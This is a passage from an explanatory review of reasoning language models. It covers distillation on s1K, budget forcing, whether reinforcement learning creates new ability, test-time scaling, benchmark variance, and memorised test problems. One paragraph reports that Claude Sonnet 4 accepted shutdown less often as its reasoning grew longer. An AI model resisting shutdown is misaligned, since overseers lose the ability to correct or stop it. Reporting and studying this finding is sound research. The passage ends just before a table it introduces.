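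Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. The next table compares the resulting model with models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on other selections from the same pool. It gives 95% confidence intervals for the difference from s1K on AIME, in percentage points.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | Difference from s1K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
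|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | – | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | −27 to −3 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity only | 26.7 | −40 to −10 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | −13 to +20 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Careful selection seems to help on AIME, though the lead over the random set is only four problems. Choosing the 1,000 longest chains also did worse than s1K on AIME, with an interval from −37 to 0, but slightly better on GPQA Diamond, where none of the differences is statistically significant. The intervals also don't account for the random choice of examples, and a different random set of 1,000 might have scored higher or lower.

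Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the set chosen only for diversity left its AIME score unchanged at 26.7%. Imitating a thousand long chains of thought is therefore not enough by itself, and the choice of questions matters.

Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. The confidence interval is too wide to tell whether the extra data helped. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 examples from R1, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on 800,000, scored higher, but both had a different teacher from s1-32B, so the amount of data may not be the reason. Muennighoff and colleagues later made a new version of s1K with R1 as the teacher and got a better model.

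An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K correct, and 63.0% in the version with R1's solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues left the wrong ones in because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. DeepSeek kept only correct answers. Neither tested how much this choice matters, but s1-32B's result shows that a student model can improve a great deal from a set in which almost half the answers are wrong.

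### What the low price leaves out

Tim Kellogg, whose notes on the experiment Willison shared, put the cost of fine-tuning the model of Muennighoff and colleagues at $6. At DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour, it would be about $14. Both figures cover only the final 26-minute run. They exclude Alibaba's pretraining of the Qwen model and Google's development of Gemini, which were by far the largest expenses. They also exclude the 59,029 solutions from Gemini, the models that filtered the questions, and the comparison runs, one of which used more than 50 times as much computing time as the final run.

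DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data cost $294,000 in total, but this excludes the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The low price covers only the transfer of an existing skill to an existing model. It depends on other companies continuing to publish strong base models and on access to a good teacher model's written reasoning, which the teacher's owner can restrict.

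### Does training create ability or draw it out?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already reason, because its pretraining data contained so many examples of reasoning, and that their fine-tuning only activated this ability. This is plausible for s1-32B, which can hardly have learned much new mathematics from 1,000 solutions that are often wrong, but could have learned to write at length, check its work and try again. They also found that the original Qwen model could not match s1-32B even with majority voting among 64 answers. This result is consistent with their explanation, because voting misses correct answers that a model finds only occasionally.

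A better test is pass@*k*, which requires only one success in *k* attempts. If a tester draws *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts gets almost no credit for it in pass@1, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up as *k* grows.

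Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning made models more reliable on problems within their reach but lost some of their rarer solutions. They tested Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than the trained version. In another run, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

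With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. On an AIME problem, 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The original model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible.

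A more serious limitation is that most of the training runs were small compared with DeepSeek's, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training would change the result. Pass@256 is also a poor measure of usefulness. Someone who gets 256 answers to a mathematics problem still has to find the right one, so a higher pass@1 makes a model more useful even if it has gained no new ability.

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek trained to make it. The distilled model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts tested, which suggests that it had learned ways of solving problems that the original lacked. They tested only one distilled model, whose training set was 800 times the size of s1K, so Muennighoff and colleagues may still be right about their own model.

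Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which parts of an answer reinforcement learning changes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, raising its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the original model's. These replacements occurred at only 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

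Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to recover 35%. Imitating the trained model's habits by rule worked much less well. Forcing the original model to write "Wait" at certain points lowered its score to 4.5%. The trained model's advantage seems to depend on making the right choice at the right moment. These choices make up 4% of an average answer, or about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything that follows.

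With 256 attempts, the original and trained models scored about the same, at 61.6% and 61.4%, which agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues. The mixture of the two reached 67.5%, but its lead over the original model was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning added new solutions.

GRPO's advantage formula helps explain why reinforcement learning can stall at the limits of the original model. If a problem is so hard that every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning provide no reward to learn from, and argues that a curriculum, which means training on problems in a planned order, can overcome this.

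Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how problem difficulty affects reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew what the models had seen. They counted an answer only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses. On problems within the original range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only occasionally, pass@128 also rose, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations that the original models almost never solved.

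These results can explain why several groups reported new abilities after reinforcement learning while Yue and colleagues did not. Yue and colleagues tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining data covers well, whereas the other groups used artificial tasks that their models had rarely seen. The models still needed some exposure during pretraining. Reinforcement learning carried skills over to a new kind of story problem when that kind made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or was absent. The experiments used tiny models and simple arithmetic, so the exact thresholds may not apply to a 32-billion-parameter model.

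Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model more reliable at small steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. If errors are independent, it will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about once in eight. This would count as a new ability when measured by pass@128, although the model could already do every step.

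## Inference experiments: what longer chains of thought add

A user can change how much a trained model reasons by cutting its chain of thought short, extending it, or running several chains on the same problem. In experiments with small open models, cutting chains short loses many correct answers, while extending them past their natural end gains few and sometimes loses some. Running several separate attempts and taking a majority vote is usually a better use of extra computation.

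### Budget forcing

A reasoning model marks the end of its chain of thought with a special token and then writes its answer. Muennighoff and colleagues control the length of s1-32B's chains by inserting or deleting this token, a method they call budget forcing:

1. The model writes its chain of thought as usual while a program counts the tokens.
2. If the chain reaches an upper limit, the program inserts the end-of-thinking token, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with what it has so far.
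3. If the model produces the end-of-thinking token too early, the program deletes it, adds the word "Wait" and lets the model continue. The program can repeat this step several times.

In one example, s1-32B was asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It spelled out the word, skipped an r near the end and counted two. The program then stopped the model from ending its chain of thought and added "Wait", after which the model spelled the word again and counted three. The program cannot check answers, so it would also have added "Wait" after a correct count.

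Muennighoff and colleagues use three measures to compare ways of controlling length. They run the same test several times with different limits. Let *A* be the set of runs, *a* the number of reasoning tokens in a run, and *f(a)* the accuracy at that length:

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}(a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max})$$

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|A|}{2}} \sum_{\substack{a,b \in A \\ b > a}} \frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$$

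$$\text{Performance} = \max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

Control is the share of runs that stay within the limits, and performance is the best score in any run. Scaling is the average slope over all pairs of runs. Suppose a model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens, 40% with 2,000 and 50% with 4,000. The three slopes are 20, 5 and 10 points per thousand tokens, averaging 11.7. Most of that average comes from the step between the two shortest runs, so a method can have a good scaling score without improving on the model's normal performance.

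| Method, tested on AIME 2024 | Control | Scaling | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7 |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0 |
| Step limit stated in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7 |
| Prompt asking for short or long reasoning | 50% | 25 | 36.7 |
| Resampling until the chain is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0 |

Stating a token limit in the prompt fails because s1-32B cannot reliably count tokens. When the prompt limits the number of steps, the model writes fewer but longer steps, so the total number of tokens hardly changes. Asking for short or long reasoning gives the steepest rise in accuracy with reasoning length, but that slope comes from only two runs.

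The negative slope for resampling means that accuracy fell as the token limit rose. At the lowest limit, 3,500 tokens, s1-32B needed an average of 655 attempts per problem to produce a short enough chain. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that chains tend to be short when the model finds the right approach immediately, and long when it makes mistakes and backtracks. On one problem, the model went straight to the correct method in the chain under 4,000 tokens, but in the one under 8,000 it backtracked a lot and gave a wrong answer.

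### How much forcing adds

Fine-tuning raised s1-32B's AIME score far more than budget forcing did. Training on 1,000 long solutions raised the score from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. Budget forcing then raised it to 56.7%, or 17 problems, with about 7,320 reasoning tokens per problem. Fine-tuning also changed what the model writes, so the gain from fine-tuning is not due to length alone.

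Forcing the model to continue brings little further gain once the program has blocked the end of the chain six times, and blocking it too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word matters little. With two blocks, "Wait" gave 53.3% on AIME, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word at all left the score at 50.0%, one problem fewer. All three words raised the GPQA Diamond score by the same four questions, and none raised the MATH-500 score.

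In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) argues that the rising curve for s1-32B mostly shows the accuracy lost by cutting chains short. Wu tested four models, including two Qwen chat models not trained on long chains, under a series of length limits, and accuracy rose with the limit in all four. Problems need different amounts of working, so each reduction in the limit makes the model answer a few more of them too early. s1-32B tolerated cuts better than the chat models and could still answer correctly with a third of its chain, because long chains often reach the answer early and then check it or solve the problem again.

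The curves for R1-Zero look similar, but they show a model improving through training. Budget forcing leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its upper limit can only cut reasoning the model would otherwise have done.

Adding "Wait" had little effect in Wu's tests. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.8% on AIME whether Wu added "Wait" zero, one or two times. About 98% of its answers stayed the same each time, and after the second "Wait" more than half of its responses repeated the previous one word for word. s1-32B solved one more problem after the fourth "Wait" but failed it after the fifth. For models other than s1-32B, Wu added "Wait" after a finished answer and sent the whole conversation back, which may change fewer answers than preventing the model from ending its chain of thought.

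In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) prevented DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters from ending their chains of thought when they normally would. Accuracy first rose and then fell on all three mathematics tests. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens, 87.3% with 1,100 and 70.3% with about 16,000. On MATH-500, the same model gained 1.5 points with about 5,000 tokens, but with 16,000 it scored 78.3%, 5 points below its score without forcing.

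Ghosal and colleagues think that extra reasoning mainly makes a model's answers more varied. They measured this variety as entropy, which is low when repeated attempts give the same answer and high when they disagree. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as chains grew to about 6,100 tokens. In their simplified mathematical picture, answers follow a bell curve with variance *σ²*, centred at a distance *d* from the correct answer, and the reward follows another bell curve with variance *τ²*. The expected reward is

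$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

and is largest when *σ²* + *τ²* = *d²*. If the model's usual answer is far off, more variety at first brings more answers near the target. Beyond that point, the answers spread too thinly and fewer of them land there.

Ghosal and colleagues go too far in concluding that the early gains are an illusion. The share of correct single answers did rise, which is what a user wants, whatever the cause. Their formula also gives credit for close answers, which score nothing on a mathematics test. The measured rise and fall is better supported than their explanation for it, although 16,000 tokens is about 40 times what the smallest model normally writes for a GSM8K problem. They did not test models with 32 or 70 billion parameters.

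Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that the effect of extending a chain of thought depends on the model. They had several models continue their solutions to 90 AIME problems for up to 40 rounds, starting each round with "Wait" or "Alternatively". QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model lost accuracy steadily. DeepSeek's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models improved in the early rounds and then fluctuated.

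All of these models were poor at correcting themselves, turning a wrong answer into a right one less than 10% of the time. DeepSeek's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models kept their original wrong answer in at least 70% of cases, which wastes tokens but does not lower accuracy. QwQ-32B-Preview kept only 32% of its wrong answers, but it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. It is the same size as the larger DeepSeek model, so size alone does not explain the difference.

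### When longer reasoning hurts

Zeng and colleagues also compared chains whose length they had not manipulated. They sampled five solutions per question and sorted them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate overall, and on AIME they were sometimes less accurate. Among questions that a model answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, the correct solutions were shorter on average for every model and test.

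Long chains may be a sign of a bad start rather than a cause of errors, since an attempt that starts badly needs more checks and fresh starts. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected this from their resampling. Forcing such an attempt to stop early would not correct it. Zeng and colleagues found that token limits below 16,000 clearly lowered AIME scores, while raising the limit further helped little. It therefore makes sense to allow a long chain without forcing one.

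In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning would lower accuracy. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. With five irrelevant statements, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest of five attempts to 30% for the longest. But R1 showed no such drop when they varied the length through the prompt, so its long attempts may again have been the ones already going wrong.

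The evidence that length itself reduced accuracy is stronger for Claude Opus 4, a closed model from Anthropic. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its chains grew longer, both when length varied naturally between attempts and when the prompt controlled it. Models' chains on this task often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. Some questions imitated famous puzzles. One gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. Models identified the birthday paradox and applied the mathematics for it, although the answer was one.

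Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. The small open model Qwen3-32B, by contrast, made better predictions when it reasoned longer. Giving the models a few examples of students with their grades largely corrected the problem. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests. These tasks show that high scores in mathematics do not guarantee reliable reasoning when a question contains misleading material, but they give little evidence of how often that happens in practice.

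Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions about its own behaviour. When Gema and colleagues asked models about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer, while R1's share stayed at about 71%.

On factual questions, a short chain seems to help more than a long one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model, correctly answered 20.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA with minimal reasoning and 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. Some reasoning can therefore help a model retrieve what it has learned. Reasoning also raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, from 12.6% to 22.4%, but it raised the model's hallucination rate from 29.1% to 48.1%. Lengthening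 the reasoning further did not reliably help.

### One long chain or several separate ones

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using more computation to answer a question. Sequential scaling extends a single chain of thought. Parallel scaling completes several chains and then chooses among their answers. The third method searches over unfinished chains, dropping weak ones and continuing promising ones. In a single chain, a model can recover from an early misconception only by revising its own reasoning. Separate chains avoid this problem, but the model can still choose a wrong answer from among them.

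Majority voting, the simplest form of parallel scaling, does little for a model that rarely finds the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that voting among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%, whereas voting raised R1's from 79.8% to 86.7%. Separate attempts do not build on one another, so more attempts by a chat model mostly produce more wrong answers. DeepSeek's small distilled models gained much more, because the right answer was often still their most frequent one:

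| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote among 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 27.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 29.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 10.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 10.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 16.7 |

With voting, the 8-billion-parameter model matches a single attempt by R1. This suggests that the smaller models fail more because they are unreliable than because they can't find solutions. Distillation enabled them to solve most AIME problems some of the time, and voting made them more consistent.

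Muennighoff and colleagues argue that lengthening one chain of thought (sequential scaling) is more effective than voting across several (parallel scaling), because a vote among 64 answers from the original Qwen chat model could not match s1-32B. But s1-32B had extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scaling method. In most comparisons within the same model, parallel scaling does better. Ghosal and colleagues gave DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem. Compared with normal reasoning, using the tokens on one extended chain lowered the score by 11.8 points, while using them on separate chains and taking a vote raised it by 10.1.

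*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on AIME 2025, especially for Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. In its sequential method, each model answered again up to eight times, with or without looking for errors in the previous answer. Even Muennighoff and colleagues reached the limits of a single chain when they prompted s1-32B to use up to 512 steps. Its responses to 12 of the 30 AIME problems exceeded its context window, and its score dropped sharply.

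*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite result for the same amount of computation. Each attempt builds on earlier ones, and the final answer comes from a vote across all attempts, with more weight for those the model wrote with greater certainty. Zeng and colleagues counted only the final revision, so they lost any correct answer that the model later abandoned. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. With six attempts by gpt-oss-20b, the seven voting rules in *The Sequential Edge* gave scores from 53.3% to 60.0% on AIME 2024. OpenAI reported 96.0% with tools, so the result may not hold for the model at full strength.

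The best way to split computation between longer attempts and separate ones also depends on the problem. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), which predates o1, found that harder questions did best with a particular mix of revisions and parallel samples. Adjusting the mix to a question's difficulty could outperform picking the best of 256 samples while using a quarter of the computation.

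A correct answer among the samples helps only if the user can identify it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that a model with short chains produced at least one correct answer to 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, but majority voting chose the correct one for only 43.3%. Zeng and colleagues tried to improve the choice by dividing each answer's vote count by the logarithm of the average length of the solutions that led to it, so that shorter solutions count for slightly more. With 16 samples, this raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model from 72.9% to 73.8%, but slightly lowered the scores of the 14-billion-parameter model and QwQ-32B-Preview.

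### What length costs on one graphics card

A common estimate of the computation needed for an answer is

$$C \approx 2 \times N \times T$$

where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of tokens it writes. The factor of two is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. For a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 7,320 tokens, as s1-32B did at its best AIME score, the estimate is

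$$2 \times 32 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}320 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{14}$$

operations. If the same model writes 700 tokens, about as many as GPT-4o on competition problems, it needs only 4.5 × 10¹³, or about a tenth as many. For the computation in the long answer, a model with 335 billion parameters, all of them active, could write 700 tokens. The small model makes up for its size by writing more.

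The formula leaves out the computation needed to look back at earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the chain. Zeng and colleagues point out that one very long chain therefore takes more computation than several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Token counts can also leave out other computation. Muennighoff and colleagues got better results than with voting by using a second model to score unfinished chains from s1-32B, but their token count excluded the scoring model's computation. For this reason, Hariri and colleagues argue that a single "budget" is not enough to compare different methods.

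A 32-billion-parameter model saves mostly memory compared with R1, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. The smaller model needs only about 14% less computation for an answer of the same length, but about one twenty-first as many parameters have to fit in memory. The memory saving lets someone with one graphics card run a reasoning model.

For that person, a longer chain of thought means a longer wait. To write each token, the card has to read all of the model's parameters from its memory. Suppose it reads 3.2 terabytes per second and the model takes up 64 gigabytes. It can then write at most 50 tokens per second in a single chain. At that speed, 700 tokens take 14 seconds and 7,320 take almost two and a half minutes. Running 64 of the longer chains one after another would take more than two and a half hours.

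Several chains can run at once, and each reading of the parameters serves all of them, so a handful may take little longer than one. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* notes that the wait then depends on the longest chain. Each chain needs memory for its own tokens, which limits how many fit on the card. Compressing the model leaves room for more chains but may lower its accuracy.

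On a mathematics problem, someone with one graphics card will usually get the best results by letting each chain finish naturally and using any spare time to take a vote among the answers from a few chains. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It is much harder to apply to long plans or advice, where two good answers may have few words in common.

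## Independent retests and new problems

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so chance alone can produce many of the leads that developers reported. Outside testers got almost the same AIME 2024 averages for DeepSeek's distilled models as DeepSeek did, but the models fell well behind o1 on contests held after their release. OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b did much better and beat o1 on two 2025 contests.

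### Chance in an AIME score

Suppose a model solves half of all AIME-type problems. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score on 30 problems and its true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points. If two such models each take a different set of 30 problems once, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 13 points. QwQ-32B-Preview's lead over o1-preview was 5 points and s1-32B's was 12, so both are within one standard error. In practice, models take the same 30 problems, which reduces the error somewhat because a hard set lowers both scores.

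Drawing more attempts at each problem removes only part of the error. Let *q_i* be the model's chance of solving problem *i*, and *k* the number of attempts at each problem. The variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(q_i) + \frac{\text{mean of } q_i(1-q_i)}{k}\right)$$

The second term comes from luck in individual attempts and shrinks as *k* grows. The first comes from the choice of problems and stays the same however many attempts the model makes. A model that always solves 15 problems and never solves the other 15 gets the same score every time, but might do better or worse on next year's exam.

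*Evaluation is All You Need* lists the scores of 64 single runs of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, which make it possible to separate the error from run-to-run variation from the error due to the choice of problems. The scores range from 60.0% to 83.3%, with an average of 71.8% and a standard deviation of 5.3 points. At that average, the full standard error of one run is 8.2 points, so the choice of problems accounts for about 6.2 (the two parts add as squares). Averaging 64 runs cuts the run-to-run part from 5.3 points to 0.7 but leaves the 6.2 unchanged. The average therefore measures the model's performance on those 30 problems precisely, but its ability in contest mathematics much more roughly.

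### Rerunning the same tests

*Evaluation is All You Need* covers 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including QwQ-32B. It ran each test 64 times in a standard set-up and then changed one detail at a time. The table compares the paper's standard results for four distilled models with DeepSeek's.

| Distilled model | AIME 2024, DeepSeek | AIME 2024, rerun | Lowest and highest single run | GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek | GPQA Diamond, rerun |
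|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 31.2 | 20.0 to 43.3 | 33.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 54.4 | 36.7 to 70.0 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 69.2 | 56.7 to 80.0 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 71.8 | 60.0 to 83.3 | 62.1 | 67.4 |

The AIME averages from the retests are close to DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek did not pick out lucky runs. A comparison of single runs could still have put the 7-billion-parameter model 10 points ahead of the 32-billion-parameter one.

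All four GPQA Diamond scores are higher in the rerun, probably because the standard set-up always listed the correct answer first. The models did best when it was in that position, so DeepSeek's lower figures may be fairer. Epoch AI's results page, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, gives 64% for the largest of the four models. That is between DeepSeek's figure and the rerun's, and still above the 60.0% that OpenAI reported for o1-mini.

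On AIME, the largest effect came from the seed, the number that starts a model's random choices. Across 16 seeds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. The next largest effect came from whether a copy of the test included the drawing code for all, some, or none of the diagrams, which changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Putting the instructions before the question or splitting the model across two graphics cards usually changed scores by less than 2 points.

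These smaller effects may be due to chance, since two independent averages of 64 runs should typically differ by nearly a point. But when the testers repeated their standard set-up on AIME 2024, 18 of the 20 models got the same average to one decimal place. The repeat probably reused the same random numbers, in which case it is little help in estimating how much scores vary by chance.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model with 20 different seeds, and single-run scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on a different computing cluster changed one model's average score over several seeds by 8 points.

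The researchers then retested a larger group of models under uniform conditions, with ten runs per model on AIME and the best settings for each. Most attempts to improve DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model through further reinforcement learning had brought no significant gain. The clearest exception was DeepScaleR, which its developers had announced as "surpassing o1-preview". It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from, and kept an 8-point lead on AIME 2025. Its 2024 score was still well below the 44.6% that OpenAI reported for o1-preview.

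Reinforcement learning on Qwen's base models often raised scores on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 10 points above its base model on the 2024 problems and 1 point below it on the 2025 ones. Gains from fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning carried over better to the 2025 problems. OpenThinker, another 7-billion-parameter model, gained 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025.

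Programs that mark mathematics answers can also reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which such programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different but equivalent form, depending on the configuration. AIME largely avoids this problem because its answers are whole numbers. MATH-500 answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, and in another study a rule-based marker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to that test. This is more than the gap between the scores of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and o1 on MATH-500.

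### Memorised problems and random rewards

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong evidence that Qwen's models had seen MATH-500 during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which DeepSeek used to make its 7-billion-parameter distilled model, reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and it answered 53.6% of all the problems correctly without seeing the full question. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, completed only 3.8%. The Qwen model completed six of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

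A model that has memorised a test can improve its score for reasons largely unrelated to learning mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO while rewarding answers by coin toss. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. On AIME 2025, faulty rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Random rewards brought little or no gain for Llama models and for OLMo models, whose training data is public, and sometimes lowered their scores.

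Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are right. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from them to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far training can move a token's probability in one update. Under random rewards, they argue, clipping strengthens whatever the model is already likely to write. For a token with a probability of 0.85 and a limit of 20% either way, the permitted band runs from 0.68 to 1.02. Clipping creates an average push back towards the band when the probability leaves it, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the push on this token can only be upwards.

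Researchers disagree about which behaviour Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended towards. Shao and colleagues point to how often it wrote solutions as computer code without running it. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for others, and training with faulty rewards raised the share of solutions written as code from 65% to about 90% or more. Wu and colleagues argue that the model was recalling memorised answers. They tested this with a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable gain.

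This experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They consist of long calculations with many decimal places, and writing code without running it may not help much with those.

Two later papers favour explanations other than memory. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is a weak reply to Wu and colleagues, whose main concern is memorised test problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a more informative experiment, which combined random rewards with questions made of random tokens. The results, including those for Qwen and Llama models, depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Random tokens cannot trigger a particular memorised solution during training,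 so the instruction may have brought out a general way of working.

Some of the apparent gains also come from an unfairly low starting point. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues found an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without training. Wu and colleagues found that the model did much better without its official chat format, and that much of the gain from training only restored that performance.

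Memorisation cannot explain most of the gains from distillation. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.1% on MATH-500, although Llama 3.1 8B could complete the text of hardly any of the problems. On AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 39.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 8.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But a high MATH-500 score for a Qwen-based model is poor evidence that it has caught up with o1.

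### Contests held after the models' release

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new contests within hours or days of the problems becoming public. It samples four answers to each problem, uses the settings that developers recommend, and checks suspicious grades by hand. Two of the contests, both held in February 2025, were AIME 2025 and HMMT, a harder tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT. The table sets the results beside the AIME 2024 scores that developers reported.

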